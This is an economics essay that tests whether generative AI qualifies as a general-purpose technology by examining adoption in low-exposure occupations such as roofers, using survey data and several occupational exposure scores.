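# Is generative AI a general-purpose technology? Testing the claim on adoption in low-exposure occupations

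## What a general-purpose technology is, and what exposure and adoption measure

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving long after it first goes on sale, and leads its users to invent further things. The steam engine, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Several economists now want to add generative AI to the list. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. Its best-known products are ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and Google's Gemini.

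One way to test the claim that generative AI is a general-purpose technology is to look at jobs where a chatbot seems least useful, such as roofing. If the claim is true, some people in those jobs should be using generative AI anyway. The test needs a definition of "general-purpose" that a technology could fail to meet. It also needs a clear account of what counts as use, because AI "reaching" a job can mean at least three different things.

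### Three marks

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) define a general-purpose technology as one that people in many sectors use, that keeps improving, and whose users invent new products and ways of working based on it. The *Journal of Econometrics* published their working paper, *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, in 1995.

Wide use is the easiest mark to grasp and probably the easiest to overrate. Computers have it, since banks, hospitals, shops and building firms all run on them. But so does the light bulb. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, point out that nearly all human labour needs lighting, and they still pick the bulb as their example of an invention whose effect on growth runs out: once every workplace had electric light, there was little more to gain from it directly. (They concede in a footnote that demand for electric light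 also brought about central power stations, so even the bulb is not a perfectly clean case.)

The computer chip is the standard example of continuing improvement. Manufacturers fitted more and more transistors onto each chip, the price of computing fell, and each drop made it profitable to put electronics into more products, including cheap toys. A firm that bought computers in 1985 had good reason to buy new ones in 1995 and use them for work the old ones could not do.

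The electric motor differs from the light bulb because its users made further inventions with it. Factory owners used to drive their machines from a steam engine through belts. When they replaced the belts with a dynamo, wiring and motors, they made a one-off energy saving in all but the simplest layouts. But an electrically powered machine can stand almost anywhere, so owners then rearranged their factories, and the new layouts raised productivity again. Most of the people who invented those layouts did not make motors.

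Improvements in a general-purpose technology and inventions that use it also encourage each other, which the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) describes as "complementarities". A cheaper chip makes it worth designing a new machine around it, and sales of that machine make it worth developing the next chip. This is why economists associate these technologies with long periods of growth.

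The definition doesn't specify how many sectors count as "many" or how fast a technology must improve. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of sixteen general-purpose technologies that starts with the domestication of plants and also includes writing, the three-masted sailing ship and lean production. The National Science Board, an American government body, counts the discipline of chemical engineering as one. An enthusiast can easily fit a new technology into such a broad category, which is a good reason to ask for evidence that could have contradicted the claim.

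### Why the label matters

Calling an invention a general-purpose technology implies that it will raise productivity growth for longer than an ordinary invention would. Suppose an ordinary invention makes workers 5% more productive and firms take ten years to adopt it. Productivity then grows about half a percentage point faster each year for ten years, and in the eleventh year growth returns to its old rate, though output per hour stays 5% higher for good. Baily and colleagues call this the light-bulb pattern. With a general-purpose technology, users' own inventions start new rises in productivity before the earlier ones have finished, and improvements in the core technology keep raising the level that firms can reach. Baily and colleagues also describe a class of inventions that make research itself more efficient, such as the microscope, and they think generative AI may belong there too.

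Gains from a general-purpose technology also tend to arrive late. In his speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) argued that to use AI well, firms will have to retrain workers, work out good practice and pay for experiments that may fail. He cited evidence from manufacturing that productivity follows a J-shape after a firm adopts new technology: it dips while the firm adjusts, and firms that get through the dip then do better than before. Electrification took decades to produce its full gains.

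If the theory predicts a slow start, then weak productivity figures today are not evidence for or against generative AI being a general-purpose technology. Researchers can observe who uses it, and for what, much sooner than they can measure its effect on productivity.

A general-purpose technology should eventually change work in most occupations, though not equally or all at once, whereas a tool for office work would concentrate its gains and disruption among desk workers. Barr noted that earlier automation mostly took over routine tasks that followed explicit rules, while AI models learn from examples and so can take on work that nobody has managed to write rules for. In his most dramatic scenario, AI agents displace a range of professional and service workers, robots and driverless vehicles take many factory and transport jobs, and human work is concentrated in a few manual or highly skilled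 trades and in roles where customers want a person.

His scenario of stalled progress is more useful here. In it, AI's capabilities stop improving and investment may collapse, yet nearly everyone could still end up using AI at work, much as they use email or search engines, which are "ubiquitous, even indispensable, but not necessarily revolutionary by themselves". AI would then meet the criterion of wide use, but its claim to the other two would look weak. Evidence of use in unlikely occupations can therefore support only one of the three criteria, and anyone who calls generative AI a general-purpose technology has to argue for the other two separately.

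### Who applies the label to AI, and on what grounds

Barr has called AI a general-purpose technology in two speeches, with slightly different force. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, given in Reykjavík in May 2025, Barr (2025) said growing evidence indicated that AI "will be" one. In February 2026 he said it looked increasingly likely "to become" one, because AI models had matched or passed human performance on harder and harder tests and adoption had been very fast by historical standards. He reported that 17% of US businesses in a Census Bureau survey were using AI in December 2025, and about 30% of those with more than 250 employees, but said the depth of that adoption "remains unclear".

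Baily and colleagues are more definite, concluding that generative AI has the characteristics of a general-purpose technology. As evidence of improvement, they cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size roughly every eight months through 2024. As evidence of further invention, they point to products that other firms and developers have built around the models, such as coding assistants, software that connects models to robots, and systems that carry out a chain of steps for a user. They also warn that firms have historically taken a long time to integrate such technologies into their work. Two of the four work at the Federal Reserve Board, and Barr cites their paper in his speech, so his view and theirs are not independent.

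An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, reaches much the same conclusion more cautiously. It states that generative AI "appears to exhibit" the three marks and that gains may not be immediate. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Ali Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) describes AI as capital, labour, infrastructure and a general-purpose technology at once. This is a way of organising the subject and adds little to the evidence.

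The case for improvement seems strong. The case for wide use is more mixed than the confident tone suggests, at least in the paper by Baily and colleagues, because it combines two kinds of evidence. Some of the evidence comes from surveys of firms and workers, which measure use. But their claim that the potential for diffusion is high relies on studies of job descriptions, which show that AI *could* help with a broad range of tasks. In the same passage, they acknowledge that a large majority of firms saw no application for AI in their business. A technology can have enormous potential in an occupation where nobody uses it, and it can also be used in an occupation where the job description suggests it wouldn't be.

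### A roofer with a chatbot

Researchers measure exposure, adoption and depth separately. Exposure is what AI could do in a job, adoption is whether the people in the job use it, and depth is how much of their work they use it for.

An exposure score is a prediction of how much AI could affect an occupation's work. Researchers typically make it by comparing descriptions of the occupation's tasks with assumptions about what AI can do. One source of these descriptions is O*NET, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that profiles more than 900 occupations and contains over 19,000 task statements.

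*Roofers*, a profile that follows the O*NET occupation code, lists core tasks such as inspecting problem roofs, setting up scaffolding, nailing metal strips over joints to keep water out, and cutting felt and shingles to fit. A chatbot cannot do any of these, though it might offer advice on some. The College Board's *Roofers*, a careers page for students, also includes estimating the materials and labour for a job, which a chatbot can help with. So a roofer's exposure is low, but it need not be zero. The score also depends on which tasks are listed. If the list leaves out emails to customers, a score that researchers build from it will miss them, however many the roofer writes.

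Roofers also have paperwork, and the job site Indeed tells applicants that they may need a computer to prepare estimates or email customers. In a 2026 column for The Philadelphia Inquirer, a small-business adviser described three construction companies whose offices use AI to draft emails and proposals, summarise long email threads and turn raw estimates into reports for clients. At a roofing firm, though, the person doing the drafting may be an office manager, in which case the firm has adopted AI but its roofers have not.

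Suppose the roofer does the paperwork personally and uses a chatbot only for quotes and emails. The roofer would answer yes to a survey question about whether people use generative AI for their job, and that answer would count the same as one from a programmer who has an AI assistant running all day. If 20 of every 100 roofers answer yes, the adoption rate for roofers is 20%.

The roofer and the programmer differ in depth of use. If the roofer works 40 hours a week and uses the chatbot during one of them, it assists 2.5% of the roofer's hours. If it saves half an hour, the time saving is 1.25% of the week. When 20 of 100 roofers save that much and the other 80 save nothing, the average saving is 0.25%. The same trade can therefore have an adoption rate of 20% and a time saving of 0.25%, and a headline that reported only the adoption rate would give a very different impression from one that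 reported only the time saving.

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, surveyed American adults in August and November 2024 and found that 26% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Users reported saving an average of 5.4% of their working time, which comes to 1.4% across all workers. Workers used the technology during between 1% and 5% of all work hours. These figures are two years old and describe an early stage, but they show that many workers can adopt a technology while using it for only a small share of their hours. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census Bureau data for the months around the end of 2025, found a similar pattern among firms. It reports that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT, and that 57% of those firms used it in three functions or fewer.

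Exposure and adoption can also diverge, though less sharply. In the 2024 surveys, Bick and colleagues found that a well-known exposure score predicted adoption quite well across occupations, but managers used generative AI more than their score implied, and office and administrative staff used it less. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which used much more detailed questions about tasks, found that exposure measures explained only about half of the variation across workers. Some people use AI for more of their tasks than others who do similar work. An occupation-level score misses this difference because it is the same for everyone in the occupation.

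A sceptic could fairly object that a roofer with a chatbot is using AI for email, not for roofing. I think the objection is right about the depth of adoption, and it is a reason to doubt that AI will make roofs cheaper. But the same objection would also rule out the computer, which economists list as a general-purpose technology. By Indeed's account, roofers use computers only for estimates and messages too.

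## Turning the definition into a test on low-exposure occupations

The idea of looking for generative AI in unlikely jobs goes back to the first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, from September 2024. In its abstract, Bick and colleagues called generative AI a general-purpose technology "in the sense that" people used it in "a wide range of occupations" and for many different tasks. In the conclusion, they reported "strong support" for that description.

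Their evidence was an August 2024 survey in which 28% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Adoption ranged from 12.5% in personal services, which include cleaners, cooks, security guards and care assistants, to 49.6% in computer and mathematical jobs. Blue-collar workers, at 22%, were slightly ahead of office and administrative staff, at just under 20%. Use also spanned many tasks, with about a quarter or more of users turning to AI for each of the ten the survey listed, from writing to coding.

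The words "in the sense that" narrow the definition to its first criterion, wide use. The survey could not have measured the other two criteria, continuing improvement and further invention. This shortcut is common. In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) complained that people had applied the label to blockchain, nanotechnology and 3D printing mostly because interest in them was widespread, and had ignored the other two criteria.

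By February 2025 the three economists had removed the claim from both the abstract and the conclusion without explaining why, although the evidence had not weakened. With a second survey from November 2024 added, Bick and colleagues put adoption between 15% and 50% in every occupation group. The abstract of the final version, which *Management Science* published online in January 2026, doesn't contain the claim either. The economists were still interested in the comparison with older technologies, since the final reference list includes Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's paper and Paul David's 1990 essay on the dynamo and the computer, both missing from the February 2025 list. Others still use the label. *Skill Deprioritization*, a later paper in the same journal that also cites the survey, opens with the question of how firms adapt to "a new general-purpose technology".

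### From gains and costs to a prediction

"A wide range of occupations" sets no minimum, so nobody could show the 2024 claim to be wrong. A prediction that could fail requires an explanation of why workers adopt a technology.

Bick and colleagues supply one in their 2026 paper on tasks. They assume that a worker uses generative AI for a task only if the productivity gain exceeds that worker's cost of adopting it. Cost here means far more than a subscription fee. Some tasks involve confidential data that managers don't want in a chatbot, some workers lack the skills or distrust the technology, and some people find AI easy to use for one task and awkward for another. Call the gain on a task *g*, and let F(*g*) be the share of workers whose cost is below *g*. The adoption rate for that task is then

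*a* = F(*g*).

Suppose costs range evenly from 0 to 10 across workers, in the same units as the gain. If a programming task has a gain of 6, 60% of the people who do it will use generative AI for it. If writing a cleaning rota has a gain of 1.5, 15% will. Nobody will use it for a task with no gain.

If generative AI is a general-purpose technology, it should offer some gain in nearly every job. Even the least exposed occupations should have at least one task with a *g* above zero, and some workers whose costs are low enough to make using AI worthwhile. Adoption in these occupations should be lower than in the most exposed ones, but above zero.

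Some gain leads to some adoption only if some workers have very low adoption costs. If costs ran from 2 to 12, no cleaning supervisor would use the technology for the rota, although it would still be useful to all of them. For generative AI the assumption looks reasonable. Many chatbots are free, and by May 2026, 55% of American adults aged 18 to 64 used them outside work, so many people had already learned the basics on their own time. Employers can still hold back adoption. In August 2024, 83% of workers whose employers encouraged AI use were using it, compared with 7% of those who reported no encouragement. Some of that gap must arise because employers encourage AI where it is already useful, but it is large enough to suggest that a lack of encouragement could prevent adoption and so hide a real gain.

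A low exposure score also leaves room for adoption. The best-known score comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. They counted a task as exposed if a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least double a worker's productivity on it. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed. A task that AI speeds up by 30% counts as unexposed, so an occupation can score near zero and still contain several tasks with modest gains.

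The prediction is about occupations, and it would be much too strong if it required some use in every task, a standard no technology would meet. In their surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, Bick and colleagues found detailed tasks for which no respondent used generative AI, including driving trucks, taking specimens from patients and preparing treatment areas. An occupation can pass the test if AI helps with only one of its tasks, and its adoption rate can be well above the rate for any single task. If a job has three tasks and 10% of workers independently use AI for each, 27% use it for at least one. In practice the same people tend to adopt it for all three, which brings the figure closer to 10%. Either way, an occupation may pass the test even if its workers use AI for only a small part of their work.

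### Same average, different verdict

In a hypothetical group of 200 workers, 100 are in high-exposure occupations and 100 are in low-exposure ones. Two technologies each have 60 users in this group, so both have an adoption rate of 30%.

All 60 users of the first technology, which might be specialised accounting software, are in the high-exposure half, so adoption is 60% there and zero elsewhere. The second technology has 45 users in the high-exposure half and 15 in the low-exposure half, so adoption is 45% and 15%. Only the second technology passes the test. It has fewer users among the workers it suits best, but it has spread to occupations where the accounting software has no use.

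The gap between 45% and 15% adoption is consistent with generative AI being a general-purpose technology. A roofer has less to gain from a chatbot than a programmer does, so the theory predicts a gap of that kind. Adoption that falls to nothing in even less exposed occupations would be evidence against the claim. The 15% is an average over half the occupations, and it could consist of 25% in the better-suited ones and 5% in the rest. The result can therefore depend on how far down the exposure ranking a researcher looks.

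### What counts as more than trivial

The prediction needs a minimum adoption rate, because one roofer in a thousand using generative AI would be weak evidence for the claim. At least three reasonable ways of setting that minimum give different answers.

The most lenient test is that adoption should exceed what survey error could produce. This is easy to satisfy for broad groups but hard for single occupations. Bick and colleagues included an occupation in their 2026 rankings if it had at least 20 respondents across four surveys. If one person in 20 reports using generative AI, the rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Some people also tick the wrong box, and if a few per cent of non-users do so, a rate of 5% might include no real users.

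Another option is to require adoption in a low-exposure occupation to reach a stated share of the average, such as a third or a half. This test could be applied to two groups in the surveys by Bick and colleagues. Personal services had the lowest adoption of the twelve broad groups in August 2024, and animal caretakers had the lowest of all the detailed occupations in the pooled surveys of 2025–26. Average adoption had reached 45% by the last of those surveys.

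| Minimum | Personal services, 2024 (12.5%; average 28%) | Animal caretakers, 2025–26 (5.3%; average up to 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly above sampling error | Pass | Doubtful |
| A tenth of the average | Pass | Pass |
| A third of the average | Pass | Fail |
| Half the average | Fail | Fail |

Animal caretakers have the lowest adoption rate but not necessarily the lowest exposure, so the table shows only how the thresholds behave. Overall adoption rose a great deal between the two columns, yet the lowest rate fell from 12.5% to 5.3%, largely because the later survey sorts workers into much finer categories. An average over a broad group hides the lowest rates within it, so generative AI is more likely to pass the test if workers are divided into a dozen groups than into a few hundred.

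A technology can also stop meeting the relative standard while gaining users everywhere. Suppose the more general of the two imaginary technologies grows from 45% to 75% in the high-exposure half and from 15% to 17% in the low-exposure half. The average rises from 30% to 46%, so adoption in the low-exposure half goes from exactly half the average to little more than a third of it, and the technology no longer passes the test.

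Requiring adoption to be rising avoids this problem, but the accounting software would then pass if it went from zero to 3% among low-exposure workers, while a technology stuck at 15% would fail. Short-run changes are also noisy. Adoption in computer and mathematical jobs was 49.6% in the August 2024 survey, but 43% once Bick and colleagues pooled it with the November one. The drop is more likely due to small samples than to programmers giving up chatbots that autumn. A real rise among cleaners or roofers would have to be large enough to tell apart from swings of that size.

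None of these standards is obviously the right one. It makes sense to choose one before looking at the data, and to publish the actual adoption rates so that readers who prefer another standard can apply it. Otherwise, a believer could pick "above zero", a sceptic could pick "half the average", and both could claim that the same survey supports their view.

### What a pass would prove

A mature general-purpose technology must pass this test, but passing is far from sufficient. Email and web search would pass it, and generative AI would pass it even in Barr's scenario of stalled progress.

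The model of gains and costs shows why a technology can pass the test while bringing little benefit. Suppose 15% of roofers use a chatbot. That could mean a gain of 1.5 with costs that range from 0 to 10, or equally a gain of 0.15 with costs from 0 to 1. The benefit is ten times larger in the first case, although the adoption rate is the same. Since generative AI is unusually cheap to try, its adoption rate is a weaker sign of usefulness than the same rate would be for a technology that required a large purchase. Bick and colleagues make a similar point about computers in their February 2025 revision, warning that similar adoption at work need not imply similar benefits.

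Failing the test would be stronger evidence than passing it, at least for a technology this accessible. Suppose, for illustration, that a true general-purpose technology that anyone can try for free has a 90% chance of passing a few years after launch, and that a useful but limited office tool has a 50% chance, because almost every job has some paperwork. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the general-purpose claim by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), while a failure cuts them to a fifth (0.1/0.5). Whatever the exact figures, a pass should shift opinion only a little as long as office tools have a decent chance of passing.

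Failing the test early is weaker evidence against an expensive technology. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, two of the twelve occupation groups had adoption rates below 10%, so the computer would have failed a strict version of the test. A failure by generative AI today would be stronger evidence, because a chatbot runs on a phone that the worker probably already owns.

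The test so far assumes that the exposure ranking is correct. If the ranking underrates an occupation, adoption there may show only that the ranking was wrong. But moving occupations up the ranking because their adoption is surprisingly high would make the test impossible to pass, since every low-exposure occupation with real use would stop counting as low-exposure. The ranking therefore has to be set before adoption is measured. The score by Eloundou and co-authors meets this condition, because they published it in 2023, before Bick and colleagues ran their first survey of generative AI use.

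### Job adverts and exposure scores as alternatives

Goldfarb and colleagues tried to test all three marks at once. They took 21 technologies from the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", a yearly list of emerging technologies, and searched for them in more than 200 million American job adverts posted online between 2010 and October 2019. They reasoned that firms hire people with new skills before they file patents, so adverts should give an earlier signal.

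They measured wide use with a Gini coefficient, which is zero when job adverts that mention a technology are spread evenly across industries and one when they all come from a single industry. For continuing improvement, they calculated the share of adverts mentioning the technology that were for research jobs. For further invention, they calculated a second Gini coefficient using only the research adverts, since a technology that helps its users invent things should turn up in research jobs in many industries. They then ranked the technologies on each measure.

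Machine learning, the family of methods that includes generative AI, came out near the top on every measure in 2019. Cloud computing, robotics and telecommunications did well on some. Blockchain, nanotechnology and 3D printing did not look general-purpose in their form at the time, so the method can give a negative result. Its results also agreed fairly well with those of an existing patent-based method and helped to predict the patent measures five years ahead.

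This test is more complete than the one on low-exposure occupations, but it has no clear cutoff either. Goldfarb and colleagues say they can only rank technologies against each other, because no one has established a threshold above which the label applies. The result also depends on timing. A researcher using 2010 data would have found machine learning concentrated in few industries and dismissed it. The data end three years before ChatGPT, and natural language processing, the field closest to today's chatbots, was the only member of the machine-learning cluster that did not look like a general-purpose technology.

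A technology can spread across industries without spreading across occupations. If a mining company, a hospital chain and a supermarket each hire five machine-learning specialists, the technology will look evenly spread across industries even if no miner, nurse or cashier uses it. Adoption in low-exposure occupations would show whether people other than the specialists use the technology. This measure is a poor substitute for evidence on invention, but it covers a gap in the job-advert method.

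Eloundou and co-authors took a third approach and estimated how broadly AI could affect work. In a 2023 working paper, they estimated that about 80% of American workers were in occupations where language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, and they concluded that the models have the traits of a general-purpose technology. Workers may not use AI as forecast, though exposure scores matched actual use fairly well in the 2024 surveys, with a correlation of 0.67 across occupation groups. But breadth of exposure is least informative about the remaining fifth of workers, whose occupations have few tasks that language models could affect, and the low-exposure test depends on those workers.

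### Doubts about the concept

Some economists question the concept of a general-purpose technology itself. In a 2008 paper, the economic historian Alexander Field doubted that economic history needs it. If scholars apply the criteria loosely, the list of qualifying technologies keeps growing and the label explains less. The boundaries of each technology are also uncertain. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Field when they conclude that machine learning, data science, big data and related technologies may be a general-purpose technology only as a group. The boundary could matter even more for generative AI, because a sceptic might say that the computer is the general-purpose technology and that a chatbot on a roofer's phone is one of the many inventions computers made possible.

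Clifford Bekar, Kenneth Carlaw and Richard Lipsey replied to the critics in a 2018 review. They define general-purpose technologies by their technical characteristics, such as having many uses, and not by their effect on economic growth, so a technology can qualify without a productivity boom. They also argue that many published tests misunderstand what the theory predicts. Their definition suits a test based on who uses a technology, because researchers don't have to wait decades for growth statistics. But they accept that some cases will always be marginal, which makes the definition less helpful for reaching a clear verdict.

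One way to handle marginal cases is to treat generality as a matter of degree. Goldfarb and colleagues cite business research that places technologies on a scale by how much they enable other inventions, with general-purpose technologies at the top. On such a scale, the 12.5% figure for personal-service workers indicates a degree of generality, and no one has to decide whether it is high enough to qualify. But a position on the scale doesn't imply, as the label does, that users' own inventions will keep productivity rising for decades. Anyone who claims this for generative AI still has to identify those inventions.

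## Choosing the low-exposure occupations

The result of the test depends on which occupations count as low-exposure. Most researchers start from the exposure score in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of the field, policy research on AI and work still relies largely on that one paper. The score is a sensible starting point, but it involves more guesswork about manual jobs than its popularity suggests.

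### From a task to a score

Eloundou and colleagues assessed the 19,265 tasks that O*NET listed for 1,016 occupations. For each task, a rater had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop, a language model and no other physical tools. The rater then judged whether the model would at least halve the time the task takes without lowering its quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that AI had helped.

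Raters labeled a task E0, for no exposure, if the model would not save that much time or if the task needed a lot of human contact. They used E1 if a chatbot alone would be enough, as with translating a letter. They used E2 if a chatbot would fall short but someone could easily build software on top of it to do the job, such as a tool for searching a company's own records. E3 was for tasks that also needed a system able to view and create still images, and Eloundou and colleagues merged it into E2 for their analysis.

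Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labelled the tasks separately and agreed on about two-thirds of the labels. GPT-4 was given each task along with its occupation. The human raters mostly rated more general "work activities" that several occupations share, usually without knowing which ones. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier cashing cheques in person and an online merchant emailing confirmations. The four co-authors labelled the clearly physical activities themselves, so the human scores for manual jobs depend heavily on the judgement of four people who don't do those jobs.

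The labels feed into three measures:

- α (alpha) is the share of an occupation's tasks labelled E1.
- β (beta) is the share labelled E1 plus half the share labelled E2. Eloundou and colleagues halved E2 because the extra software takes further investment.
- ζ (zeta) is the share labelled E1 or E2, which makes it an upper bound.

O*NET marks some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and a core task counts twice as much as a supplemental one in an occupation's score. With the human labels, the average occupation has an α of 0.14, a β of 0.30 and a ζ of 0.46. When people quote "the Eloundou score" without specifying the measure, they usually mean β.

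### A roofer's score, task by task

A rater who applied these rules to a roofer's work would probably label it like this.

| Task | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set up scaffolding | E0 | Needs hands |
| Nail metal strips over joints | E0 | Needs hands |
| Cut felt and shingles to fit | E0 | Needs hands |
| Inspect problem roofs | E0, perhaps E3 | Someone has to climb up, though a model could study photographs |
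| Estimate materials and labour | E2 | Needs measurements and current prices, which extra software could supply |

If the five tasks count equally, α is 0, ζ is 0.20, and β is 0.10. If estimating is supplemental and the other four tasks are core, estimating gets one-ninth of the weight, so ζ falls to 0.11 and β to 0.06. If the rater then decides that photographs would halve the time an inspection takes, β rises to 0.17, about the average for occupations that need three to twelve months of preparation, such as bank tellers and customer service representatives. O*NET lists more than five tasks for roofers, so each label counts for less, but one or two debatable labels can still move a manual occupation a long way up the ranking.

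In the published results, 34 occupations had no exposed tasks on any measure, whether people or GPT-4 rated the tasks. They include dishwashers, short-order cooks, stonemasons, motorcycle mechanics, meat packers and professional athletes. The list includes roofers' helpers but not roofers, so at least one rater judged that AI could speed up part of a roofer's job.

Low-exposure occupations can still be skilled. Occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship have an average β of 0.04, compared with 0.42 for those that require no on-the-job training, many of which require a degree instead. Some scores are also counterintuitive. Barbers scored fairly high, which Eloundou and colleagues attribute to not weighting tasks by importance. Presumably a barber's bookings and records counted as much as the haircuts.

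### Abilities, patents and chat logs

Other researchers have ranked occupations using quite different data. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) summarises three of the best-known methods.

Felten and co-authors scored occupations by the abilities they require rather than by their tasks. They asked members of the public how relevant nine areas of AI were to each of 52 human abilities in O*NET, such as understanding speech or spotting problems. An occupation scores low if AI has little relevance to the abilities it relies on most, and dancers scored lowest in the 2021 version. An ability-based score can reflect a roofer's emails even if nobody listed them as a task. But it is less precise, because two jobs that need the same abilities get the same score even if their paperwork is very different.

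Michael Webb compared the text of patents with the text of job tasks. An occupation scores low if inventors have patented little that resembles its work. Patents mostly cover physical devices and systems, and Webb's study came out before ChatGPT, so a low score on his AI measure is weak evidence that a chatbot would be useless in the job.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock rated work activities on 23 questions about their "suitability for machine learning", such as whether the work is repetitive and predictable and whether it produces data. These questions fit the predictive AI of the 2010s better than they fit a chatbot. Massage therapists, plasterers and animal scientists were among the lowest scorers in their 2018 paper. But Eloundou's human raters put animal scientists among the five most exposed occupations on both α and β. The choice of score could therefore determine whether an occupation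 is a test case or a control.

Eloundou and colleagues checked their own score against these and several older ones. Together with wages, the other measures explained between 61% and 73% of the variation in their score. The abilities score added almost no explanatory power once the rest were included.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, took a fourth approach and measured what people do with a chatbot. It used about 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to some of O*NET's 332 broad work activities, and an activity counted only if it made up at least 0.05% of use. The researchers then adjusted for how often Copilot completed the task and how much of the activity it could help with, and weighted the result by the activity's importance in each occupation.

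Many of the lowest scores went to the expected jobs. Dishwashers scored 0.018, roofers 0.009, housekeepers 0.008 and pile-driver operators zero, while interpreters and translators scored highest at 0.492. But the bottom forty also includes oral surgeons (0.026), phlebotomists, who draw blood (0.022), and prosthodontists, the dentists who fit crowns and dentures (0.015). Animal care workers scored 0.24, the same as secretaries, although animal caretakers had the lowest adoption rate of any detailed occupation in the surveys by Bick and colleagues. This is possibly because anyone can use Copilot, and a pet owner's question about training a puppy looks much like an animal trainer's.

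Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, show that exposure scores from chat logs mix what AI can do with who uses the platform. When they swapped one platform's data for another's and changed nothing else, the estimated effect of AI on employment changed by a factor of 1.9. Data from the consumer and business versions of one company's product gave estimated effects in opposite directions.

Chat logs have a worse defect for this test, because a score based on use partly measures adoption. If many roofers started using Copilot, their score would rise and move them out of the bottom of the ranking. Researchers who picked occupations with low Copilot scores would therefore be picking ones where they already knew use was rare. Scores that combine Eloundou's ratings with usage data, such as one from Anthropic economists that draws on conversations with their company's chatbot, Claude, have the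 same defect to a lesser degree.

### The bottom ten in job adverts

O*NET describes occupations in general, and its lists can lag behind what employers now ask for. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) instead uses a sample of 9.4 million American job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. One language model extracted three to ten tasks from each posting, and a second labeled them under rules close to Eloundou's. The average posting had a β of 0.40. The ten occupations with the lowest β are listed below.

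| Occupation | Mean β |
|---|---|
| Textile and garment pressers | 0.057 |
| Carpenters' helpers | 0.052 |
| Short-order cooks | 0.043 |
| Nuclear technicians | 0.042 |
| Dishwashers | 0.041 |
| Refuse and recycling collectors | 0.035 |
| Signal and track-switch repairers | 0.023 |
| Moulders and casters (not metal or plastic) | 0.018 |
| Aircraft cargo handling supervisors | 0.010 |
| Pile-driver operators | 0.000 |

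Most of these occupations are unsurprising, but nuclear technicians look out of place. The instructions to the second model may explain their low score, because they required E0 for any task that involved inspections, repairs or decisions requiring a credential. That rule would also make the roofer's inspection E0 whether or not photographs might help, so a low score can reflect the instructions as well as the job.

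The advert-based scores moved over time as employers rewrote their postings, but mostly in high-exposure occupations. The bottom third hardly changed.

### How scores age

Every rating reflects what AI could do, or what the raters thought it could do, at the time. Eloundou's raters had to assume a model that could take in no more than 2,000 words and knew nothing from the past year unless the user supplied it. The image system they imagined could not watch video or read precise measurements from a picture. Today's models have overcome all of these limits to some degree, and as agents they can also carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. E0 was a reasonable rating for a roof inspection in 2023 but may not be now. Yet *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a study of working conditions, still used GPT-4's 2023 ratings as its main measure of exposure to language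 models.

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) tried to measure how exposure scores age as AI improves in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. They split O*NET's tasks into 99,157 subtasks and had three language models rate each one for four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models, and agents. The score averages the share of time AI could save, the share of the work it could finish alone, and the share in which people have no lasting advantage. If AI could save 30% of the time on a task but finish none of it alone, and people kept a lasting advantage in 90% of it, the score would be (30 + 0 + 10)/3, or about 13 out of 100. Under Eloundou's halving rule, the same task would score zero.

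The average occupation's score rose from 12 before chatbots to 27, 36 and then 45 with agents. Computer programmers gained 65 points, while dishwashers gained 9.0, roofers 9.5 and housekeepers 11.4. The old scores are therefore a poor guide to the most exposed occupations, but the jobs at the bottom have largely stayed there. Some of that stability comes from the method, because at every stage physical presence was one of the reasons a rater could give people the advantage, which limits how far a manual job's score can rise.

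Dominski and colleagues also found that the change in an occupation's score predicts generative AI use better than its level does, with correlations of up to 0.77 for changes and no more than 0.57 for levels. They argue that the level includes exposure to older machine learning, which is unrelated to chatbot use, and that subtracting the first stage removes it. The argument is plausible, but it may apply mainly to their own score, since Eloundou's ζ is a level and its correlation with adoption was 0.73. A score based on change is still attractive for choosing low-exposure occupations because it leaves out older technology that is irrelevant to the test.

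Exposure scores also depend on the rater. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), Yin, Vu and Persico gave three newer models the same tasks and Eloundou's rubric. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between the highest and lowest model, and agreement on labels fell as low as 57%. In one application, the estimated effect of AI on local employment went from significantly negative to positive but insignificant, depending on which model rated the tasks. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, they advise researchers to report results from several models.

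Differences in models' average scores are a serious problem for anyone who defines low exposure by a fixed cutoff, such as a score below 0.10. If one model's average is 0.15 and another's is 0.54, the same cutoff will pick out a large part of the workforce with the first model and almost nobody with the second. A rule based on rank, such as the lowest tenth of occupations, is much safer as long as the models put occupations in a similar order. They did in Dominski's study, where the correlation between any two models' occupation scores was above 0.9 even though their average scores differed.

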